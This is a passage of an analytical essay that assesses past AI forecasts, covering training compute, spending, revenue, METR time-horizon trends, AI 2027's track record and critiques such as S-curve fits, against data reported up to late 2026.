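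Questions that everyone answered for a date that has now passed give the fairest evidence, because they resolve whether the forecast was too high or too low. The panel has few of them so far. Its experts' forecasts for the end of 2025 were about 10 points too low on FrontierMath and less than 2 points too low on AI-assisted work. These errors are modest compared with the surveyed researchers' 28-year error on the first Millennium problem.

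## Forecasts of computing power, spending and revenue

Forecasts of computing power, spending and revenue test exponential growth bias more directly than forecasts of benchmark scores, because benchmark scores cannot exceed 100 percent. If AI forecasters generally neglected compounding, they should have underestimated all of these quantities, with the largest errors where growth was fastest. They did underestimate revenue, but several overestimated the training compute of individual models, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

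### A trend that doubled every 3.4 months

In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* compared the training compute of well-known AI systems. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017. Along the trend line, compute doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than tenfold a year.

OpenAI didn't predict how long this trend would last. It thought the trend could continue for several more years if companies had enough reason to pay, and that it would be a mistake to rule this out. But it also warned that cost would eventually limit growth, and that no one can tell from a past trend when it will end. iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* was less cautious, telling readers to "expect trend to continue".

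By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations to train. The table projects that number from the end of 2017 to the end of 2026 in three ways. The 18-month doubling time is OpenAI's figure for Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer chips.

| Method | Operations at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Adding the last year's rise every year | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Doubling every 18 months | 10²⁵ |
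| Doubling every 3.4 months | 5 × 10³² |
| Largest models, according to Suleyman | Over 10²⁶ |

If the largest models are not far above 10²⁶ operations, the straight-line forecast is too low by a factor of about 70, and OpenAI's trend is too high by a factor of about five million. Someone with the most extreme form of exponential growth bias would have made a much better forecast than someone who extended the trend perfectly. The exponential forecast is also very sensitive to the doubling time. AI Impacts quotes OpenAI's original text, which gives a rounded figure of 3.5 months, and using that instead of 3.4 months nearly halves the forecast for 2026.

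A rough budget would have exposed the problem in 2018. OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware costing less than $10 million. If the figure was $5 million and a dollar bought 40 percent more computing power each year, the trend would have required $1 trillion of hardware for a single run before the end of 2023. That is how much OpenAI said the world spent on hardware in a year. Carey (2018) was already asking how long such growth could last in *Interpreting AI compute trends*.

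*“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings.

### Four to five times a year

Epoch AI later collected far more data and estimated that training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year from 2010 to May 2024. Over nine years, OpenAI's higher rate would produce at least a thousand times as much growth.

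AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, account for part of the difference. They generated their own training data by playing simulated games, which took far more computing power than other systems of the time needed. This made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch AI found that compute for the largest models had grown 4.2-fold a year since about 2018 when both programs were excluded, compared with 3.3-fold when they were included.

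Growth in the computing power used to train the largest models probably also slowed around 2018. Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with what existing hardware could handle, so researchers could scale them up quickly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters of chips. It isn't confident in this explanation.

To check its growth rate, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after a training run of about 3 × 10²³ operations. Growth of four to five times a year gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. The agreement is a weak test, because the growth rate came from data that included GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2-fold a year among notable models and 6.9-fold among the largest. A forecaster in 2020 could therefore have expected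 anything from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate for GPT-4 is near the middle of that range, but the top of the range is nearly nine times the bottom after less than three years of growth.

Epoch AI estimates that training Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If training compute kept growing four to five times a year, the largest models would take between 3 × 10²⁷ and 6 × 10²⁷ operations at the end of 2026.

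### What Anthropic disclosed

Outsiders can seldom check estimates of the computing power used for AI models because companies usually keep the figures secret. Anthropic made an exception in December 2026, when its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of the computing power used for these models had typically been too high.

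backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the statement that many of these models used "considerably less", and adds that the figures include the later stages of training, in which models learn to solve problems and follow instructions. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶.

Anthropic may also be unusual. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The disclosure therefore doesn't prove that the world's largest model fell short of Epoch AI's trend, but it does mean that some leading models used at most a thirtieth of the compute that trend would give for the largest model at the end of the year.

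McCandlish also said that much of the recent improvement in AI had come from better algorithms, not just more computing power. A forecaster who predicts AI capabilities from training compute could therefore underestimate them even if the compute forecast is too high.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains some of the most specific projections. He expected training compute and the size of the largest chip cluster each to grow about 3.2-fold a year, and world investment in AI to double every year. He measured clusters in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the chip most in demand among AI companies at the time.

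An audit of his projections against public data up to June 2025 found them mostly accurate. Four large technology companies planned to invest about $320 billion that year, though not all of it in AI, while his trend implied roughly $300 billion of AI investment worldwide. The audit's findings on training compute were less certain. It put xAI's Grok 3 above his trend line and recent OpenAI and Anthropic models below it by a factor of two to three. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, was speculative and probably too high, since most Claude models released a year later used under 10²⁶. A lower estimate would put the model even further below the line.

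Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made similar projections for the scenario *AI 2027*. The table compares both sets with later data.

| Quantity | Forecast | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster in 2026 | Aschenbrenner: 1 million H100 equivalents | About 880,000 in the largest data centre by June |
| World AI investment in 2026 | Aschenbrenner: $500 billion | Approaching $1 trillion |
| Spending on AI data centres in 2026 | Dean: $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion |
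| Share of world AI compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2025 | Dean: 11 percent, rising to about 16 | 20 to 30 percent |
| Training compute of a leading model in early 2026 | Aschenbrenner: 7 × 10²⁶; Dean: 4 × 10²⁷ | Under 10²⁶ for most Claude models that year |

The figure of 880,000 comes from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since xAI opened its Colossus site with 100,000 H100s in August 2024. Aschenbrenner's forecast was about chips working together on one training run, and no company had confirmed a run anywhere near that size when the audit appeared. The range of 11 to 16 percent assumes that the three companies' combined share grew as fast as Dean expected the leading company's share to grow. The investment figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute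 (yet)*, which may define AI investment more broadly than either forecaster did.

Investment was higher than forecast, leading companies had a larger share of the world's AI chips, and the largest data centre was about as big as expected. These conditions should have made training runs at least as large as forecast, but the runs for most Claude models were much smaller.

Dean's method suggests that the forecast went wrong by assigning all of a company's training compute to one model. For the model that the scenario's leading company finishes in February 2026, he started with a world stock equivalent to 18 million H100s. He gave the company 9 percent of them and assumed that it would use 40 percent of its share for training, which leaves about 650,000 chips. Running for eight months at 30 percent of their maximum speed, these would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. A company that trains several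 models, or abandons some runs, would use much less compute on each, even if Dean estimated its chips correctly. He may also have overestimated the share of compute that the company would use for training.

Exponential growth bias can't explain these errors. Dean projected that the leading company's total compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, and he compounded that rate correctly. His forecast of training compute was still far above the amount used for most Claude models, so he was probably wrong about how companies would use their chips.

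### The cost of the largest training run

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament were much more conservative. They forecast how much developers would spend on computing power for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Rose Hadshar and the Institute compared their answers with the assumptions in an Epoch AI model of when AI might transform the economy.

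| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Growth in cost per year | 6 to 11% | 6 to 20% | 34 to 91% |

The model's median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's assumptions and 2065 with the superforecasters' assumptions about spending and algorithms. Spending growth contributed more to the gap than any other assumption.

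But Hadshar calculated these rates from participants' forecasts for 2024 and 2050, so they are averages over 26 years, not forecasts for the next year or two. Someone who expected costs to triple by 2030 and then level off would also have a low average. Epoch AI's range extended historical trends and did not represent its staff's overall views.

The forecasts for 2024 are easier to score. Dean uses an estimate that GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train, which makes the superforecasters' median of $35 million too low by a factor of almost three. At a growth rate of 11 percent a year, $35 million would take ten years to reach $100 million. The experts were closer, and may have been only slightly too low if Epoch AI's lower estimate of $60 million for 2023 is right.

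OpenAI had probably finished this training run before the tournament ended. Dean dates GPT-4's training to mid-2022, and participants could change their forecasts until 31 October 2022, but OpenAI didn't release the model until March 2023. So when the superforecasters underestimated the run's cost, they were missing information about the present that no method of extrapolating from public data would have supplied.

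Some forecasters saw a flat trend in training costs. One team noted that costs seemed "stuck in the $10M figure" for several years. Another observed that OpenAI's 2018 trend would have required a run costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Because that exponential trend had failed, forecasters had good reason to doubt the next one. Others expected fast growth to continue until it reached limits set by technology companies' budgets or national income. They followed Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines, which assumed that developers would spend far more on training. Cotra and these forecasters were right about the direction of costs up to GPT-4, which cost about twenty times as much to train as GPT-3.

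Growth since then is harder to measure. Gemini Ultra used about 2.5 times as much compute as GPT-4. If each dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing power every year, Gemini Ultra would have cost around $160 million. That implies growth of 40 to 50 percent a year, within Epoch AI's range and well above the tournament's.

Anthropic's disclosure makes the superforecasters look better, though. Dean's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply a price of about $2.50 per H100-hour. With that starting price and the same yearly improvement in value, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $100 million in 2026. Most of that year's Claude models may therefore have cost no more to train than GPT-4 did four years earlier. The tournament asked about the *largest* run, which could have cost many times more, so this doesn't show that the forecast of 6 to 11 percent was accurate. But the forecast shouldn't be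 judged on the assumption that the cost of single runs rose sharply.

Companies' total spending on computing power has grown much faster. By Dean's estimates, OpenAI's rose 11- to 22-fold between 2022 and 2024, to $5.4 billion. That is about 3.3- to 4.6-fold a year, though Dean presents the two-year increase as a yearly rate. Besides training, this money pays for experiments and for running models for customers.

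### Revenue

Forecasters underestimated revenue more consistently than computing power or spending. The revenue figures below are annualised, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Forecast | Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Aschenbrenner: one leading company | End of 2025 | $20–40 billion | $30.4 billion for those three combined |
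| Aschenbrenner: one leading company | Mid-2026 | $100 billion | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, by July |
| *AI 2027*: largest AI company | September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic combined | End of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Todd: leading AI companies combined | End of 2026 | $225 billion | Not yet known |

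The AI Digest survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later calculated that the three companies' combined revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $22 billion, so a correct starting figure could have removed about 40 percent of the error.

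Some respondents may also have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of annualised revenue at the end of the year. For a growing company, the total would be lower. This mistake probably wasn't common. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the year's total.

Neglect of compounding explains even less of the error. Many respondents expected growth of two- to threefold a year. Compounding at the midpoint, 2.5-fold, from August 2024 gives $15.9 billion after 16 months, almost exactly the median forecast. Adding 150 percent of the starting figure per year, without compounding, gives $14.1 billion. That is less than $2 billion lower, whereas the median forecast was more than $14 billion too low.

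The 2026 forecasts allow a better test because forecasters could see how much revenue had grown in 2025. Someone who expected the same $24 billion increase again would have forecast about $54 billion for the end of 2026. The superforecasters predicted $90 billion, about three times the level at the end of 2025. If they made the forecast earlier, when revenue was lower, they expected even faster growth.

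Dean's revenue projections for *AI 2027* also assume compound growth. He started from OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and projected that the leading company would earn $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. A straight line through the first two figures would reach only $10 billion in 2026. But Dean assumed that growth would gradually slow, and the scenario's figure for September 2026 was too low by a factor of 1.7. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than the fictional company's, although many readers had considered the scenario extreme.

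A forecast that correctly extrapolated the 4.8-fold growth of 2025 would also have been too low. It would have put revenue at roughly $75 billion by the end of July 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had already reached $100 billion, according to Todd. Growth had sped up, with revenue doubling about every four months instead of every five.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that revenue would double every six months came closest, but he expected a single company to reach $100 billion in revenue by mid-2026, and it took OpenAI and Anthropic combined to reach that figure. In the June 2025 audit, revenue was the weakest of his projections, several months behind schedule. The projection looked much better a year later, which is a reason not to judge a long-term forecast by its first checkpoint.

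Todd's forecast may prove too high, as he said in October. But at the pace of the first seven months of 2026, revenue would reach about $230 billion by the end of the year, so his doubt makes sense only if growth had slowed since July or he expected it to.

### Errors in opposite directions

Forecasters underestimated revenue, investment in 2026 and, in the 2022 tournament, the cost of the largest training run. They were roughly right about the size of the largest data centre. People who extended the 2018 trend greatly overestimated training compute. Aschenbrenner and Dean probably did too, although the figures for the largest models are still secret.

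Differences in temperament can't fully explain this. In the same document, Dean underestimated revenue and data-centre spending but apparently overestimated training compute. The Metaculus forecasters whom Prieto scored also overestimated computing power, so the error was not limited to enthusiasts.

Better algorithms might explain both of Dean's errors. If they let companies build more useful models with less training compute than he expected, customers would pay more and training runs would be smaller. But companies also earn more by selling to new customers and finding new uses for existing models, so revenue could have exceeded the forecasts even if algorithms had improved as he assumed.

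## Forecasts made by extending trend lines

Some people forecast AI by deliberately extending exponential trends, so exponential growth bias can hardly affect them. If critics such as Marcus are right, these forecasters should instead expect too much progress. Their record on time horizons doesn't show this so far. Their forecasts for 2025 included some that were too high and others that were too low, and the best-documented forecast for 2026 was probably too low. The same trend lines seem to have been much worse at predicting how well AI would do real work.

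A forecast made by extending a trend line can be wrong because the trend slows down, or because the trend continues but measures less than people assumed. Results from newer models can reveal a slowdown. To check whether the trend measures the right thing, researchers have to compare benchmark results with performance on work outside the benchmark.

### One chart, several growth rates

When METR first published its time-horizon chart in March 2025, it reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using 228 tasks instead of 170. The table shows how the doubling time depends on the tasks and on where the fit starts. Its last two columns extend each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, to the end of 2026.

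| Fit starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon at end of 2026, old tasks | Horizon at end of 2026, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 26 hours | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 62 hours | 124 hours |

All six forecasts compound growth correctly, but the highest is six times the lowest. The slower trends are based on more data. For comparison, extending the gain in minutes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.5 in a straight line would have given about 12 hours.

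Part of the speed-up comes from METR's choice of tasks. On the new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so the results depend heavily on guesses about how long the others take.

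Uncertainty about those human times affects the estimated growth rate less than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in several ways that allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A claim that horizons are doubling every four or five months is therefore safer than a claim that a model can do 12-hour tasks.

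Equal steps on the chart aren't equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Getting from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models went through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which makes the trend since 2024 look faster. This explains only part of the speed-up, because the horizon kept doubling about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes.

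### Schrittwieser's eight-hour day

In a September 2025 essay, Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

Schrittwieser's prediction for mid-2026 is close to a pure extension of METR's original trend line. When he made it, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. From there, horizons would reach eight hours in late August 2026 if they doubled every seven months, or in late July if they doubled every 196 days. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, so his prediction was right, though slightly too cautious, on the measure he was extending.

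His wording is stronger than the measure supports, though. A model with an eight-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. At 80 percent success, the longest horizon METR had reported by May was just over three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the stated task times are for a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do what a professional who knows the project does in a day.

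The prediction for the end of 2026 looks doubtful. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. One research group's tasks can't settle a claim about many industries, but they show that a model can lead on benchmarks without matching the experts in a particular workplace.

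### Cotra's 24 hours

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised this because growth might have sped up.

Like Todd, she had seen two possible growth rates and chosen a number between them. Her forecast implies a doubling time of about 174 days. Extending the trend since 2024, on the tasks METR was then using, gave 62 hours. That was well above her 80th percentile, so she must have thought the fastest growth was unlikely to last. METR published its steeper estimates two weeks later.

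The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By itself, the estimate is weaker evidence than it seems because its 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Extending the three trends on the new tasks to February gives about 7, 8 and 10 hours, all inside the interval, so it couldn't show which trend was right. Estimates near the top of the scale also depend on the details of the calculation. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

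Cotra gave more weight to individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. She no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, close to the result of extending the steepest trend.

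METR may never be able to measure whose forecast was right. Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set, and Cotra's original forecast is above that. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check. The best available substitute is an estimate by Naam, who used the Epoch Capabilities Index to infer that METR's chart would have shown a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for 1 September 2026. The 50 percent horizon is always longer than the 80 percent one, so on this estimate Cotra's median was too low four months before the deadline.

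People who extend trend lines have also forecast too much progress. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. He explained that such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then, more than three times what GPT-5 had reached (Greenblatt, 2025). His forecast for the following year was too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was about two (Mowshowitz, 2026).

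### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, used a model of time horizons that allowed for faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year.

The scenario described the path its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast. The two differ because a delay can be much longer than a speed-up. Someone can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still expect AI to arrive later. Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario would therefore not necessarily show that its authors had been too optimistic.

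When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80 percent time horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that a graph from *AI 2027* showed this horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year, almost ten times as long. However, the graph contained an error that made progress look further behind the forecast than it was. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates that horizons had grown at 66 percent of the pace on the graph, but at 104 percent of the pace in a central run of the forecasting model that was supposed to have produced it.

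The group also graded its other predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. That figure is an average by category, which the group preferred because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75 percent. The clearest overestimate was on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems. The group had predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. Computing power was mostly on pace, and revenue was slightly ahead.

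If everything had continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, its transition from automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. AI Futures Project expected growth in training compute and the number of researchers to slow, so it moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By November 2026 the group had changed its mind. METR had spent months studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less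 than a 4 percent chance.

The forecasters whom many readers had considered extreme became more cautious during 2025, then found that they had underestimated the speed-up in AI progress. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

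This reversal depends heavily on one investigation of one company. METR would not have been surprised by any true figure from 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Progress on time horizons may still be behind the original model's forecast. A central run of that model reaches 80 percent success on tasks of three working weeks, or about 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The time horizon would have to grow more than fourfold from Naam's September estimate in four months to reach that length.

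The new forecasts are also extrapolations, and their dates again depend on which trend the forecaster extends. Extending an estimate of AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027 for AI that can replace the best researchers, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about its inputs. Fitting an exponential curve to Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Neither forecast accounts for AI speeding up the research that improves it.

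Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more researchers would have to get done for this feedback to double the pace of AI progress. AI capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up only the researchers' work speeds up algorithmic progress by the square root of that amount, so researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to about ten times to allow for discoveries becoming harder to find, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

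Better AI could then speed up researchers further, which would keep shortening the doubling time. Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is too recent to score, and the staff's impressions are weak support for it. But if she is right about the feedback, even extending METR's steepest trend line would underestimate progress.

### Company leaders and Kurzweil

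Company leaders seldom explain which trend they are extending, and their dated predictions have done badly. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached a verdict on five prominent forecasts and counted four as misses. Three were by company leaders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI agents to join the workforce, Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei expected it to be writing 90 percent of code that year. The fourth was by Geoffrey Hinton, a scientist who pioneered the methods behind modern AI. In 2016 he advised people to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to surpass them within five years. The number of US radiologists rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023.

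The one correct forecast came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk rather than a company leader. He had bet the researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system did so in July of that year. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance.

Five forecasts are a small sample, and the Ledger chooses the most prominent ones. Its other seven haven't settled, and most have later deadlines. In one of them, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and early advocate of extending exponential trends in computing, predicts that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029 by being indistinguishable from a person in conversation. When people disagree about how soon something will happen, the most optimistic dates come due first, so an early count will overstate the share of misses. Long-range surveys have the reverse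 problem, because only the pessimists can be proved wrong early.

Some verdicts also depend on definitions. The Ledger counts Altman's forecast about agents as a miss. But *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would start to work more like employees in 2025, and AI Futures Project graded that prediction as fairly accurate. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in over $500 million in annualised revenue.

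Company insiders estimated the speed-up in AI research better than outsiders did. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz, who was surprised that so many outsiders found METR's result surprising. But Anthropic was estimating what was already happening, not forecasting, and it could measure models that the public hadn't seen, so it didn't need to be better at extending a trend line.

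### An S-curve that had already turned

Ge and colleagues made the most specific objection to METR's trend. In February 2026 they fitted a single S-curve to METR's data:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂),

where h is a model's 50 percent horizon, d its release date and γ the ceiling. The numbers δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it turns. By their fit, growth had stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

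An S-curve of this kind is exactly halfway to its ceiling when it turns. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 came out shortly before and after that date, with horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on METR's old tasks. The ceiling must therefore be about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. Opus 4.5's best estimate was already 289 minutes, although the uncertainty was large enough to include 200. (Ge and colleagues used data that ended with a model released just before it.)

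Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the ceiling, because the 95 percent interval for its horizon starts at 5.3 hours. METR measured it on the new tasks, which raised some models' horizons. But adjusting the ceiling upward by 55 percent, the largest rise for any model METR re-estimated, brings it only to about 5.2 hours. The plateau in the paper's simplest curve therefore looked very unlikely within weeks of publication.

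The S-curve passed closer to the data than METR's exponential, typically missing a model's horizon by about 5 minutes rather than 18. But Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors on a logarithmic scale, where a few minutes matter a lot for GPT-2 and hardly at all for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that it uses the same 15 models to fit the curves and to judge them. METR argues against fitting S-curves before growth has visibly slowed, because tiny differences in the early data can then lead to very different ceilings.

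Their other model, which multiplies separate S-curves for basic abilities and step-by-step reasoning, is harder to dismiss. They estimate that basic abilities reached their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. This model's forecasts are almost the same as those from METR's line until early July 2026 and then flatten, so it is compatible with the result for Opus 4.6.

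Ge and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of this model, the growth rate falls each time a technology passes its turning point. Without new technologies, the doubling time should therefore get longer. METR's doubling time has become shorter, which could be because reasoning was a new technology, but that explanation works only until reasoning passes its turning point too.

The evidence since then is thin but doesn't look like a plateau. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the results were consistent with roughly on-trend progress. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains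 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The latest evidence comes less than five months after the two-part model's forecast begins to flatten, so a slower plateau remains possible.

### Slower growth in computing power

A trend can also slow because companies can't keep increasing what goes into it. Time horizons and training compute have both grown at fairly steady rates since 2019. Suppose the growth rate of the horizon, g_h, depends on the growth rates of compute, g_C, and of algorithms, g_A:

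g_h = a × g_C + b × g_A,

where a and b are constants. If researchers find better algorithms only by running experiments, and the experiments need computing power, then g_A is proportional to g_C. In that case g_h is too, and halving the growth rate of compute doubles the doubling time of the horizon.

A time horizon of one month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is 2.8 doublings above 24 hours. Reaching it would take 20 months at METR's original rate, but 39 months if compute grew half as fast. A forecast that only extends the line on METR's chart would miss this delay, because the past data contain no slowdown.

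The weak point is the assumption that algorithmic progress depends only on compute. Cotra says that researchers' labour also matters and that AI is now multiplying it. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models that used under 10²⁶ operations, so if growth in the largest training runs slows, progress in capabilities need not slow at the same rate. But Anthropic still needs compute for experiments, so its progress could slow if its total supply stopped growing.

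### When the benchmark continues but real work lags

Naam argues that time-horizon trends overstate what AI can do in real research. As evidence, he compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that AI does for their own staff. He estimates that, for the same models, METR's chart implies an 80 percent horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google observed. He puts the horizons implied by *AI 2027* at 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

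The gap is larger still for the best model available. The 26.7-hour horizon that Naam inferred for September is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

It was a mistake to treat METR's chart as a forecast of jobs in general, and METR had warned about much of the problem. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success and answers a computer can check. Its researchers had found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. METR also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

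Naam's numbers are open to several objections, three of which he answers in his essay. One is that the capabilities index might not be the ideal measure. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours, whereas the longest 80 percent horizon METR had measured by May was 3 hours 6 minutes. That is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, rather than 133 times. The gap is still large, although this compares an Anthropic model with OpenAI's.

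Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google wouldn't show what the best models can do. Nobody outside the company can check this, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Naam criticises Anthropic for that and for the redactions in METR's assessment.

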